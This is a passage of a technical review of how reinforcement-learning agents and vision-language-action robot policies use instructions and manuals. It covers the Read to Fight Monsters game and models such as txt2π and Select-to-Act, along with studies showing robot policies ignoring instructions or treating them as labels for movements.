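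The instruction names a team to defeat. The document lists the members of each team and the modifiers that beat each element. The game draws new assignments for every episode, and no assignment of monster, team, modifier and element occurs in both the training and held-out games. There are more than 2 million possible sets of rules, so memorising them is not practical.

In an example from Zhong and colleagues, the instruction is "Defeat the Order of the Forest". The grid contains a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and an arcane hammer. The document has seven sentences, which amount to this:

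- The Rebel Enclave consists of the jackal, the spider and the warg.
- Arcane and blessed items beat poison monsters.
- The Star Alliance consists of the bat, the panther and the wolf.
- The Order of the Forest consists of the goblin, the jaguar and the lynx.
- Gleaming and mysterious items beat cold monsters.
- Grandmaster's and Soldier's items beat lightning monsters.
- Fanatical and shimmering items beat fire monsters.

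To win, the agent has to go through seven steps:

| Step | What the agent starts from | Where it looks | What it finds or does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The instruction | The instruction | The target is the Order of the Forest |
| 2 | The team's name | The document | Goblin, jaguar, lynx |
| 3 | These three names | The grid | The fire goblin |
| 4 | The word "fire" | The document | Fanatical, shimmering |
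| 5 | These two modifiers | The grid | The fanatical sword |
| 6 | The sword's position | The grid | Picks up the sword |
| 7 | The goblin's position | The grid | Fights the goblin |

Only two of the seven sentences matter in this game. The agent can find the sentence about the Order of the Forest from the instruction alone. The instruction doesn't mention fire, so the agent must look at the grid and notice the goblin's element before it can find the sentence about fire monsters. If the goblin's element were lightning, the agent would need a different sentence, even with the same instruction and document.

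The other monster and weapon make the task harder because the arcane hammer beats the poison bat, so an agent may correctly match a weapon to a monster and still have the wrong pair.

The difficulty depends little on the amount of text. In *SILG*, Zhong, Hanjie and colleagues (2021) compared several such environments. They counted about 30 words of text per game in both Read to Fight Monsters and MESSENGER, but six references that the agent has to follow through the text in Read to Fight Monsters and only three in MESSENGER.

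### How txt2π filters in both directions

Zhong and colleagues designed a model called txt2π for this game. It starts with the instruction. One network turns the instruction into a vector c_goal, and another turns each word i of the document into a vector h_i that also reflects the words around it. The model then computes

a_i = exp(c_goal · h_i) / Σ_j exp(c_goal · h_j)

c_doc = Σ_i a_i h_i

This is attention, as in EMMA, but the query comes from the instruction. If the attention works as intended, c_doc mostly represents the sentence about the Order of the Forest, which completes step 2.

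The model does the rest in a stack of five FiLM² layers. Let X stand for the features of the grid and x for the features of the text. The first half of each layer is almost the same as FiLM:

V_vis = ReLU((1 + γ) · Conv(X) + β), with γ = W_γ x + b_γ and β = W_β x + b_β

Conv is a convolution, which computes new features for each cell from that cell and its neighbours, and ReLU sets negative values to 0. In the second half, the grid filters the text:

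V_text = ReLU((1 + Γ) · (W x + b) + B), with Γ = Conv_γ(X) and B = Conv_β(X)

The text vector W x + b is the same for the whole grid, but Γ and B differ from cell to cell, so each cell gets its own filtered version of the text.

In a made-up example, the text vector has two numbers, one for the rule about fire and one for the rule about poison, and both are 1. Γ is (0.5, −1) in the goblin's cell and (−1, 0.5) in the bat's cell, and B is 0. The goblin's cell receives (1.5, 0) and the bat's cell receives (0, 1.5), so each cell keeps only the rule that applies to its monster.

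The layer adds the two halves and also produces a summary of the grid:

V = V_vis + V_text

s = MaxPool(V)

MaxPool takes the highest value of each feature anywhere on the grid. The next layer uses s as a new query to the document, and its text input is

[c_goal ; c_inv ; c_doc ; attend(document, s)]

where c_inv describes what the agent is carrying. If one layer has picked out the fire goblin, s can carry the information "fire", and the next layer can look up the rule about fire monsters. That is step 4. The stack of layers gives the model room to go from the document to the grid and back several times, but it has to learn from reward alone to use the layers in this way.

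There is some evidence that the agent filters out irrelevant text. When Zhong and colleagues plotted the attention weights, attention conditioned on the instruction consistently fell on the clause that named the target team. In the later layers, attention fell mostly near mentions of modifiers and monsters, particularly those present on the grid.

### Why several models win half the games

The researchers first compared models on the simplest version of the game. The monsters stand still, each team has one monster, each element has one effective modifier, and the sentences have fixed wording. All models trained on a 6 × 6 grid. These are their win rates with rules that never occurred in training:

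| Model | 6 × 6 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|
| txt2π | 83% | 66% |
| Without attention from the instruction to the document | 49% | 35% |
| Without attention from the grid to the document | 49% | 40% |
| Without the grid's modulation of the text | 49% | 35% |
| FiLM | 49% | 32% |
| Plain convolution | 25% | 13% |

Four quite different models won 49% of games on the small grid. Zhong and colleagues found that the reduced versions of txt2π often picked up a random weapon and then attacked the correct monster. With two weapons to choose from, this wins about half the time. These agents had learned to use the instruction and the information about teams (steps 1 to 3 in the table), but not the rules about weapons (steps 4 and 5).

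The win rate alone would not have shown this. An agent that ignored the instruction but used the rules, picking up a random weapon and attacking the monster that weapon beats, would also win half its games. An agent that chose both weapon and monster at random would win a quarter, as the plain convolutional network did.

The plateau at 50% suggests that the agent needs all the filters, but the agent may also have got stuck there during training. An agent that always finds the right monster and guesses the weapon can't improve until it connects the monster's element, the right sentence and the right weapon, and it gets no extra reward for getting only part of this chain right. Removing filters may have made it harder to get past this point, even if not every filter is essential to a particular step.

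Even the complete txt2π can get stuck. Its win rate of 83% had a standard deviation of 21 points over five training runs, as would happen if one run had stayed near 50% while the others won most games. In *Reader*, Dainese, Marttinen and Ilin (2023) also trained txt2π on versions with only one moving monster, where guessing the weapon again wins half the games. When the document used varied, natural wording, txt2π was still at 50% after 100 million frames of play. With two moving monsters, it stayed at 24%, about the same as choosing both the weapon and the monster at random.

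For the SILG benchmark, Zhong and colleagues later added a memory to a model with FiLM² layers, and it won 99.2% of held-out games in the simplest version. In principle the agent doesn't need a memory here, because the grid and the inventory already determine the best move, but the researchers suggest that it may keep the agent from repeating the same actions. They also found that merging the instruction, the inventory and the document into one string lowered the model's performance, more so in this game than in the others. A model that reads one long string has to find the instruction before using it to filter the rest.

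### The full game

In the full game, the monsters move, teams have several members, several modifiers beat each element, and the sentences come from human-written templates. When txt2π trained on this version from the start, it won only 23% of its training games.

Zhong and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, adding one difficulty at a time and starting each stage with the models from the previous one. On the 6 × 6 grid, the models won 84% of training games in the simplest version, 85% after the monsters began to move, 77% with larger teams and more modifiers, and 65% with natural wording. Models that skipped the intermediate stages and went straight from the simplest version to the full game won only 40%.

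The results on held-out rules were lower:

| Trained on | Training games | Held-out rules, 6 × 6 grid | Held-out rules, 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 grid | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| 10 × 10 grid | 61% | – | 43% |

With new rules, txt2π scored only about a point lower in the simplest version of the game. In the full game, it scored 10 points lower on the small grid and 18 points lower on the large one, so it probably relied partly on patterns specific to the training games. Models trained on the small grid did better on the large grid than models trained on the large grid, but the results varied so much between runs that this could be chance.

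Zhong and colleagues say people can consistently solve the game, but don't give a win rate. In the SILG study, a human expert won every game of the simplest version, in an average of six steps. No one seems to have published a comparable figure for the full game.

Some of the agents' losses were not failures of reading. The weaker agents sometimes picked up the wrong weapon, but they also sometimes ran from the monsters until time was up. To measure how hard the fighting is apart from the reading, Dainese and colleagues let a planning algorithm try out moves in the real game program. It won 97% of games with one moving monster and 83% with two.

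### Filtering by position

A model can also find the right sentence without understanding it. Dainese and colleagues noticed that in the original version with moving monsters and simple wording, the sentences always come in the same order. The first is always about cold monsters, for example, and the last about the Star Alliance, so a model can learn where each element's rule appears. Only the version with natural wording shuffled the sentences. Zhong and colleagues' main comparison of models also used simple wording, so txt2π may have had this help when it won 83% of games.

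To separate these difficulties, Dainese and colleagues created eight versions of the game, with one or two monsters, simple or natural wording, and a fixed or shuffled order. Their agent, Reader, learns a world model and plans with it. One part of the model predicts how the grid will change and doesn't use the text. Another part uses the instruction and the document to predict the reward. This second part still has to find the relevant sentences, but it can do so after the planner has proposed a particular fight, so it only has to determine whether that monster and weapon are right.

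The researchers tried two networks for predicting the reward. With a standard Transformer, Reader won 79% of games when the order was fixed and 37% when it was shuffled, averaged over the four versions of each type. With a network based on txt2π, it won 63% when the order was fixed and 55% when it was shuffled. The Transformer did better only when it could rely on position. A fixed order is therefore a poor test of whether an agent can use a real manual, because a new manual may put the same information in a different place.

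### A manager that reads and a worker that doesn't

txt2π has to learn to read, to choose a target and to dodge monsters, all from a reward at the end of the game. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning by Reading Manuals*, divided the work between two networks. The manager reads the instruction and the document and names objects for the agent to reach. The worker sees the grid and the position of the current target, and chooses the moves. It never sees the text.

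The manager plans backwards. In the example above, it starts from the instruction, matches "Order of the Forest" with the document, compares the result with the names of the objects on the grid, and selects the fire goblin. It then repeats the process with the fire goblin as the previous target and selects the fanatical sword. The worker receives the two targets in the opposite order, so it fetches the sword first. Because the manager plans backwards, it needs only one new fact from the document at each step. A manager that plans forwards has to select the sword first, which requires already identifying the goblin as the target.

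These are the win rates in the full game, all without a curriculum:

| Agent | 6 × 6 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|
| txt2π | 23% | – |
| Worker with random targets | 12% | 12% |
| Manager plans forwards | 43% | 47% |
| Manager plans backwards | 84% | 96% |
| Worker with the correct targets | about 86% | about 96% |

The manager that plans backwards was almost as good as a perfect one. Most of the remaining losses came when monsters trapped the agent in a corner, which happens less often on the larger grid.

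The forward planner won almost exactly half as many games as the worker could win when given the correct targets. This is the expected result if the manager picks the right monster but guesses the weapon, which is also what kept the reduced versions of txt2π at 49%.

The comparison with txt2π isn't quite fair. Wang and colleagues let an agent wander at random, collected 100,000 sequences in which it happened to reach the right weapon and then the right monster, and trained the manager to reproduce these targets. Each sequence identified the two correct objects, while txt2π had to learn which were correct from wins and losses. The researchers also gave the agent a list of all objects and their positions. But the forward planner had the same advantages and still won only half as often as the backward one, so more direct training wasn't enough without a suitable order for the lookups.

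The manager filters the text only once, before anything has moved, a weakness that Read to Fight Monsters doesn't expose. In MESSENGER, it won 93% of held-out games in stage 2, but only 13% in stage 3, where two entities with the same name differ only in how they move. Wang and colleagues consider stage 3 unsuitable as a test of reading, because the manual alone doesn't contain everything the agent needs. But the missing information appears on the screen a few moves later, and Hanjie and colleagues' human expert made good use of it. A manager that could revise its plan after watching the entities move might be able to do the same.

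### One sentence at a time

In Select-to-Act, which Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, the agent picks a single sentence from the document, acts on it for ten steps, and then picks again as the game goes on. They argue that earlier models blur the meaning of individual sentences by combining the whole document into one vector.

A selector scores each sentence by comparing it with the current state. In training, it turns the scores into probabilities, as the *Civilization II* agent did, and samples a sentence from them. In tests, it takes the sentence with the highest score. A second network, the executor, chooses moves based on the state and the selected sentence. The state also includes the instruction, so the agent always knows which team to defeat.

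The selector learns from the total reward over the ten steps that follow its choice. The game gives no reward until the end, so the researchers trained another network to predict the reward of each step and trained the selector on these predictions. They also added a small bonus when the vector for the sentence resembled the average vector for the states the agent went through while using it. The agent did worse without the bonus or when the bonus was too large.

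These are the win rates in the eight versions of the game. Reader and Select-to-Act trained on about 1 million frames of play, and txt2π on 100 million.

| Version | txt2π | Reader | Select-to-Act | Planner with the real game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monster, simple wording | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| One monster, simple wording, shuffled | 68% | 85% | 92% | 97% |
| One monster, natural wording | 50% | 79% | 83% | 97% |
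| One monster, natural wording, shuffled | 50% | 63% | 79% | 97% |
| Two monsters, simple wording | 24% | 50% | 60% | 83% |
| Two monsters, simple wording, shuffled | 24% | 47% | 55% | 83% |
| Two monsters, natural wording | 24% | 24% | 30% | 83% |
| Two monsters, natural wording, shuffled | 24% | 24% | 29% | 83% |

Select-to-Act did at least as well as the other readers in every version. With one monster, its advantage over Reader was largest when the document had natural wording in shuffled order, the hardest text to search. But with two monsters and natural wording, it won only 29% or 30% of games, not much more than the 25% for choosing a monster and a weapon at random. The figures for the other agents are identical to those Dainese and colleagues published three years earlier, so the comparison also depends on both teams having used the same conditions.

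The sharp drop with two monsters makes sense because the agent then has to combine sentences. It needs only the rule about the monster's element when there is one monster, but with two it needs the sentence about the team to decide which weapon rule matters. The selector scores each sentence against the current state and has no obvious way to use what it read in one sentence to choose the next. The agent still won 60% with simple wording, so it must sometimes have combined the facts.

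It is also unclear how much the agent gains from changing sentences during a game. The game with the fire goblin was over by the eleventh frame, so an agent that selects a sentence every ten steps would have made at most two choices. Zhang and colleagues got similar results selecting a sentence every 5 steps and every 20, but clearly worse results selecting one at every step. If most games are about that short, the advantage probably comes more from giving the executor one clear sentence than from switching to another at the right moment.

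### Translating the whole manual first

An agent can also process the entire manual before acting. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) had a language model turn a description of Read to Fight Monsters into a Python program that predicts the next state and the reward. They checked the program against recorded games, sent its mistakes back to the language model to fix, and then planned with the finished program. An irrelevant rule does no harm because it becomes code that has no effect in the current game.

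After 50 calls to GPT-4 Turbo, the program predicted every recorded step correctly, and the planner did as well as it would have with the real game. But the test was much easier than the original because the monsters stood still and the rules were the same in every episode. The planner also needed a perfect program. With a rival method's program, which was 64% accurate, planning was no better than moving at random.

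Robots that operate household appliances can use a similar approach. *Robot Operation of Home Appliances by Reading User Manuals* (2025) describes a system in which a vision-language model uses the manual to write down the appliance's possible states, the available actions and their effects. The model uses the instruction only to determine the goal. For example, "Set cooking power to high and cooking time to 2 minutes" specifies two settings and leaves the others open. A person who wants warm bread can give the robot a short instruction and leave it to find the rest in the manual. *CheckManual* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this kind of task, with manuals of several pages, because earlier research on robot manipulation had mostly ignored manuals.

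### The four cases compared

Agents that read only a manual also have to filter the text, but the sentences have fewer links between them. The *Civilization II* agent needed one sentence for each action, and EMMA needs one for each entity. Hanjie and colleagues found that EMMA gave most of the weight to the correct sentence, even for entities it could identify only by playing.

| Text | What the agent filters | What it uses to filter | Typical failure |
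|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The image or screen | The words of the instruction | It carries out the task it knows from that scene, whatever the instruction |
| Manual with strategy advice | The sentences | The state of the game and the action it is considering | It picks irrelevant sentences when the manual has no advice for the situation |
| Manual with dynamics descriptions | The sentences | Each entity's symbol, and in LED-WM also its movement | It can't tell which sentence belongs to which of two entities with the same name |
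| Instruction and manual together | The sentences and the screen | The instruction, then facts from the document and the screen in turn | It uses the instruction but not the rules, so it attacks the right monster with a random weapon |

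## Whether agents use the text they are given

A robot can often do the right thing without using its instruction. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a vision-language-action model on RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated manipulation tasks such as putting a can in a drawer and closing it. The version with instructions succeeded in 47.8% of trials, while the version that never saw an instruction, in training or in the test, succeeded in 44.6%. The first score is therefore very little evidence of how well the model follows language, because the test hardly required it to.

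### How much an instruction can add

Xu and colleagues derived their limit on what an instruction can add in a few steps. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the recorded action. The entropy H measures uncertainty in bits, with H = −Σ p log₂ p over the possible outcomes. Once the scene is known, the instruction reduces the uncertainty about the action by

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ)

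Mutual information is symmetric, so this is also the amount by which the action reduces the uncertainty about the instruction:

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a)

The last term can't be negative, and therefore

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Suppose the scene with a closed drawer always came with the instruction "open the drawer" in training. The instruction then has probability 1 given the scene, so H(ℓ | v) = 0 bits, and the instruction doesn't help predict the action.

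Now suppose another scene contains a bowl, a drawer and a stove. Half of its recordings came with "put the bowl in the drawer" and half with "put the bowl on the stove". Then H(ℓ | v) = −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit. If the two tasks need different movements, the instruction can be inferred from the action, so the subtracted term is 0 and the instruction adds the full bit. Without the instruction, the best a policy can do is give each movement a probability of ½. If the two sentences were different wordings of one task, H(ℓ | v) would still be 1 bit, but the instruction would add nothing.

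When training maximises the log-probability of the recorded actions, I(a; ℓ | v) is also the average log-probability that the best possible policy loses by ignoring the instruction, and it can be tiny. If the image reveals the task in 95% of the recorded moments and leaves two equally likely tasks in the other 5%, the loss is at most 0.05 bits, but a policy that ignores the instruction will choose the wrong task half the time in the ambiguous scenes. Even in those scenes, the arm soon moves visibly towards the drawer or the stove, and the image reveals the task from then on, so only the first moments of a recording train the network to connect the words with the movement.

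### The same limit for manuals

Xu and colleagues discuss only robots, but the argument carries over to manuals. Replace the instruction with the manual Z and the image with everything the agent has observed, o, and let a be the best action:

I(a; Z | o) ≤ H(Z | o)

If the manual is the same in every game, H(Z | o) is 0. The best policy with the manual is then also the best policy without it, so reading can only help the agent find that policy sooner. In *Civilization II*, where the manual is always the same, the agent had 500 practice games per turn, far too few to find the best policy. It won more games with the real manual than with scrambled text because the real manual helped it learn faster.

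Rules that vary between games, like the roles in MESSENGER, change this. Three entities can be assigned to three roles in six ways. If all six are equally likely and the screen gives no clue, the manual contains log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits about the roles. For its first move, the agent needs only the log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits that identify the entity with the message.

Even then, an agent that can safely try every key doesn't need the manual. The observations o include what the agent has seen since the game began, so H(Z | o) falls as it plays. Reading is necessary only if the variation also affects the best action. A benchmark that rewords the same rules for every game raises H(Z | o) without giving the agent any more reason to read.

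### Robots that were never told the task

Lian and colleagues also trained their model with and without instructions on LIBERO, whose tasks come in four groups. These are the success rates:

| LIBERO group | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three groups, each scene has one task. In Goal, ten tasks share a scene, so a policy that picked one of them at random would succeed about 10% of the time. The bound predicts this pattern, since the instruction adds nearly 0 bits in the first three groups and up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits in Goal.

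The table shows which tests need the instruction. It doesn't show that the policy trained with instructions ignores them, although Lian and colleagues tend to describe the result that way. In Goal, that policy clearly used the instruction, though perhaps only to tell ten familiar sentences apart.

In another experiment, they trained both versions on two large collections of real robot recordings. The version without instructions had a training error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the version with them. In SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks different from the recordings, the version without instructions almost never succeeded, while the version with them succeeded in 55.2% of trials. A policy can evidently have a low training error and still be useless in new surroundings. But the comparison also suggests that the version with instructions did learn something from them.

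Their remedy, LangForce, trains the policy to choose actions from which one could guess the instruction. The aim is to increase

log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

In the scene with the bowl, the image alone gives each instruction a probability of ½. A movement towards the drawer raises the probability of the drawer instruction to 1, a gain of 1 bit. If the scene already reveals the task, the probability of the correct instruction is 1 from the start, and no action can raise it.

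In LangForce, Lian and colleagues added 64 learned tokens that carry information from the vision-language model to the network that produces the movements. One training branch places the tokens before the instruction, so they have access only to the image, while the other places them after it, so they have access to both. LangForce raised success in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. The extra tokens alone account for about 2 points of that gain. On a real arm trained with blocks of other colours, LangForce picked up a red block in 9 of 30 trials, compared with 2 of 30 for the ordinary model.

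It is less clear that the gain comes from the stated objective. In the published loss, the first term uses tokens from the branch that has seen only the image. Those tokens can't carry any information about the instruction beyond what the image shows, so the term mostly trains the model to predict instructions from scenes. It may help by preserving the model's language ability, which the researchers also observed. In RoboCasa the success rate rose from 47.8% to 52.6%, which is hard to attribute to better instruction following because instructions had added only 3 points there. Lian and colleagues think a lasting solution has to come from the data, and recommend recording more scenes in which several tasks are possible.

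### Words as names for movements

A policy can respond to every instruction without understanding it. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this with a coffee-making task in which the robot must pick the upper or lower of two objects. The instruction names the object by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). In training, "red" went with a downward movement, but the test puts the red object on top. All the objects, positions and movements are familiar, so a failure can't come from an inability to reach the object.

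The first three rows below are what one would expect from three kinds of policy, and the others are the measured rates of grasping the correct object:

| | "top" | "bottom" | "red", now on top | "blue", now below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Finds the named object* | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| *Ignores the words, takes the upper object* | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| *Treats each word as the name of a movement* | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
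| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

GR00T-N1.6, a model from Nvidia, almost perfectly matches the third row. Its 5% is far below the 50% it would get by guessing, so it must have responded to the word "red", which made the arm go down. Being-H0.5 is closer to the policy that ignores the words, though its 45% for "blue" shows that it didn't always take the upper object. π0.5 often stopped moving, possibly because the word and the image conflicted.

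In one task from the same benchmark, models learned to pack a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. When they were told to pack fries and then a drink, success fell from between 40% and 75% on the trained sequences to between 0% and 15%. The models tended to reach for the burger, which came first in every training sequence.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* calls for new designs that protect a model's reasoning from the demands of fast control, but doesn't test one. It does compare pretraining data. On CALVIN, a test of up to five consecutive tasks in an unfamiliar scene, adding images and text to the robot data raised the average number of tasks completed from 3.86 to 4.09. On LIBERO it made little difference, since even a model with no robot pretraining scored 97.4%. In a separate test without a robot, training a small model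 on such a mixture made it better at locating things in images but not at planning. Most of that gain disappeared when the model received a single low-resolution image, as fast robot policies do.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, studied what a policy does when it fails. They changed the instruction or the scene in 381 trials with π0.5, mostly so that the trained movement no longer fitted, and people classified the recordings. The robot carried out the original task in 52% of trials and another task from its training in 15%. It met the changed requirement, or nearly did, in 27%, and its behaviour was incoherent in 4%.

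When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of an instruction at once in the Goal scene, the robot switched to another task it had been trained on in 21 of 30 trials, which suggests that it was not ignoring the words. They conclude that the instruction retrieves a trained movement, much as a label would, and that vision then adjusts the details. In one test they swapped the named object with another and also shifted the objects by 10 cm. In all nine trials the robot adjusted accurately for the shift but grasped the wrong object, which now stood roughly where the named object had been.

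While the robot worked on one task, they also repeatedly replaced the network's internal representation of the image and instruction with one from another task. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, and in none of 200 trials without the replacement. This confirms that the representation influences where the arm goes, but the replacement included an old image as well as the other instruction, so the words alone may not explain the effect.

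The mathematics of this failure mirrors the earlier bound. With a standing for the choice of a movement, exchanging the scene and the instruction gives

I(a; v | ℓ) ≤ H(a | ℓ)

If every recording of an instruction shows much the same movement, H(a | ℓ) is close to 0, and the policy can learn to choose that movement with little use of the scene. Collecting more recordings of the same kind doesn't help. Chen and colleagues found that going from 25% to 100% of the original data left success on swapped positions and changed tasks at least 34 points below normal.

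Further training the ordinary model by reinforcement learning on the training scenes, with a reward for success, didn't help either. Its scores on these tests stayed within 4 points of where they had started. A trained movement earns the full reward in a familiar scene, so the reward creates no pressure to change it.

### Training the same words with different movements

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on scenes in which the same instruction requires a different movement. In simulation, they mirrored scenes, replayed the mirrored movements and kept the recordings that succeeded. They put each original recording and its mirrored version into the same training update.

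Their first attempt with one group of tasks failed. Mirroring the scene from front to back changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in roughly the same parts of the image, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The policy could no longer rely on the instruction alone, and the image didn't show which version of the scene it was in. Mirroring from left to right avoided this problem.

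On LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO, the full method raised π0.5's average success from 36% to 59% when positions were swapped and from 21% to 28% when tasks were changed. Success on the original LIBERO stayed at about 96%. Most of the gain on swapped positions came from the new recordings, and the pairing added only a few percentage points.

The real-robot experiment is particularly convincing because the researchers kept the amount of data fixed. They made 400 recordings with all the objects in one layout and another 400 spread over four layouts. With objects in new positions, the policy trained on one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials, and the policy trained on four layouts succeeded in 30. With pairing added, the four-layout policy succeeded in 35.

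The policy improved only on the distinctions that the new data required. When the instruction named a new destination, the policy used the old one in 29 of 30 trials before the new training and in only 3 afterward. When the instruction named a new object, the policy still picked up the bowl. Every instruction in that group of training tasks mentions the same black bowl, so those tasks never required the policy to distinguish the word "bowl" from any other object's name.

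### Does the robot ignore the words or use them as a label?

Lian and colleagues describe a policy that acts on the scene and ignores the instruction. Chen and colleagues describe one that uses the instruction to pick a trained movement, whether or not that movement suits the scene. Moving the object while keeping the instruction the same doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, because both predict that the arm will go to the object's old position.

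Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, added a second test that keeps the scene and asks for a different object in it. They recorded where the gripper first closed. The possibilities are:

| What the policy relies on | Object moved, same instruction | Same scene, different object requested |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | The object's old place | The place for the scene's original task |
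| The instruction as a label | The object's old place | The place where the requested object stood in its own training task |
| The named object in the image | The object's new place | The requested object |

When the object moved, five of the six models tested went almost exclusively to its old place. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. When the request changed, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the place for the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 went to where the requested object had been in training, although it was now somewhere else.

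So each account is right about some models. In these LIBERO tasks, the scene and the instruction each identify the task, so a policy can fit the training recordings by relying on either one. Each team also chose conditions that favour the shortcut it found. Lian and colleagues measured how much a model can achieve from the scene alone, while Chen and colleagues' clearest cases come from the Goal scene, where ten tasks share a layout and a policy that relied on the scene alone would have failed in training.

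### Finding the object and reaching elsewhere

π0.5 often failed to reach the moved object, but Zhang and colleagues found signs that it had located it. They measured the attention from the words naming an object to each part of the image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of this attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. In π₀ and π₀-FAST, which had the same original vision-language model, attention didn't follow the bottle. The difference was already there before the models trained on LIBERO.

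Attention alone doesn't show that a model uses what it has located, so Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes by which the instruction influences the action. On the grounding route, information passes from the instruction to the image tokens and then to the action tokens. On the direct route, it passes from the instruction to the action tokens without going through the image. For this test they used a stricter count, which excluded trials where the arm might have reached the object by following a movement trained for another task.

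π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials with both routes open, 64 with the direct route blocked, and none with the grounding route blocked. The instruction was therefore guiding the arm towards the object through the grounding route and towards the object's old place through the direct route. In the original scenes, the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked, so an ordinary test would never have revealed this conflict.

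Their remedy changes the policy only at run time. π0.5 produces each series of movements by starting from random noise and adjusting it in small steps, in a direction called the velocity, v. Pathway-Separated Guidance, or PSG, computes the velocity with and without each route, then uses

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

Here v_g is the change due to the grounding route, for the names of objects in the main camera's image, and v_d is the change due to the direct route. The researchers set a to 5 and b to 1.

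In a made-up case along a single line, positive numbers point to the moved object and negative numbers to its old place. If v is −0.5, the policy heads for the old place. With v_g at 0.2 and v_d at −0.6, PSG gives −0.5 + 5 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.1, which turns the arm towards the moved object. CAG, an alternative from *When Vision Overrides Language*, strengthens the effect of the whole instruction. If that effect is the sum of v_g and v_d, −0.4, strengthening it pushes the arm further towards the old place. This happened with a can of soup, which the arm reached in 21 of 50 trials without CAG and 5 of 50 with it.

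On the Object group of LIBERO-PRO, PSG raised success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%. The policy never reached the new position of a milk carton without PSG, but did so in 46 of 50 trials with it. PSG did not help with barbecue sauce, where the name drew little attention to the right object. It also helped less over long distances. When the target had moved more than 30 cm, PSG increased how often the arm reached it from 24% to 50% of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 13%.

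### One test for several remedies

Xu and colleagues' own remedy, APT, trains the movement network on images and actions alone before introducing language. They hope that starting from a network that can already control the arm will avoid the unhelpful updates that a randomly initialized network sends back into the vision-language model. They report an average success rate of 27% on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 11% for π0.5 and 14% for LangForce.

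Part of this advantage probably comes from a mistake in the test. Chen and colleagues point out that LIBERO-PRO's published code gave the policy the original instruction even when scoring it on the changed task, so a policy that followed its instruction would fail. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, π0.5 scored between 0% and 1% in the four groups with changed tasks. With the corrected code, Chen and colleagues measured scores for π0.5 between 11% and 53%, with an average of about 26%. APT's reported average for the same groups is 28%. The same mistake may explain the 0% that Xu and colleagues report for OpenVLA where the task had changed, but not where only positions had changed.

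Zhang and colleagues tested several methods themselves. These success rates are averages over three LIBERO-PRO groups, except for the last column, which covers the original LIBERO:

| Method | Extra training | Objects moved | Task changed | Original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | – | 31.7% | 29.6% | 96.7% |
| π0.5 with CAG | No | 29.6% | 32.1% | 87.7% |
| π0.5 with PSG | No | 44.7% | 34.3% | 95.2% |
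| APT | Yes | 18.8% | 30.9% | 96.1% |
| Residual Semantic Steering | Yes | 46.1% | 37.1% | 96.6% |

Here APT had almost no advantage over π0.5 with changed tasks and did considerably worse with moved objects. It did better than π0.5 in Xu and colleagues' trials on a real robot, which the mistake in the code didn't affect. With unfamiliar objects, APT succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and π0.5 in 11. With unfamiliar objects, containers and surroundings, APT succeeded in 28 of 40 and π0.5 in 16.

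PSG performs nearly as well as the best of the trained methods when objects are moved, although its developers chose its settings using some of the starting positions they later tested it on. No method succeeds in even half of the trials in either kind of changed situation.

### What to do and how to do it

An instruction can also describe how to carry out a task. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, contrast "put the carrot on the plate" with "grasp the carrot by its green end". A policy that treats sentences as labels for tasks can handle the first but has no obvious use for the second.

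They collected failed attempts by five models and had a vision-language model write a correction for each, such as a direction to move in or a part of the object to grasp. Of 50 corrections that they checked, 44 matched the actual failure. They then repeated each attempt from the same starting position, either with a new random seed and no correction, with the correction, or with a reversed correction that recommended the opposite. The table also includes models that they later trained themselves:

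| Models | New seed only | Correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general models | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two models designed to follow instructions better | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| Five models retrained with the usual instructions | 13.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Five models retrained with detailed instructions | 14.4% | 12.1% | 9.6% |

The comparison between the first two columns is somewhat biased against the corrections, because the corrected attempts kept the random seed that had already led to failure. The comparison with reversed corrections doesn't have this problem, and there the corrections helped the general models hardly more than the reversed ones did. LangForce, one of the two models designed for better instruction following, recovered from 6.0% of its failures with corrections and 9.5% with a new seed.

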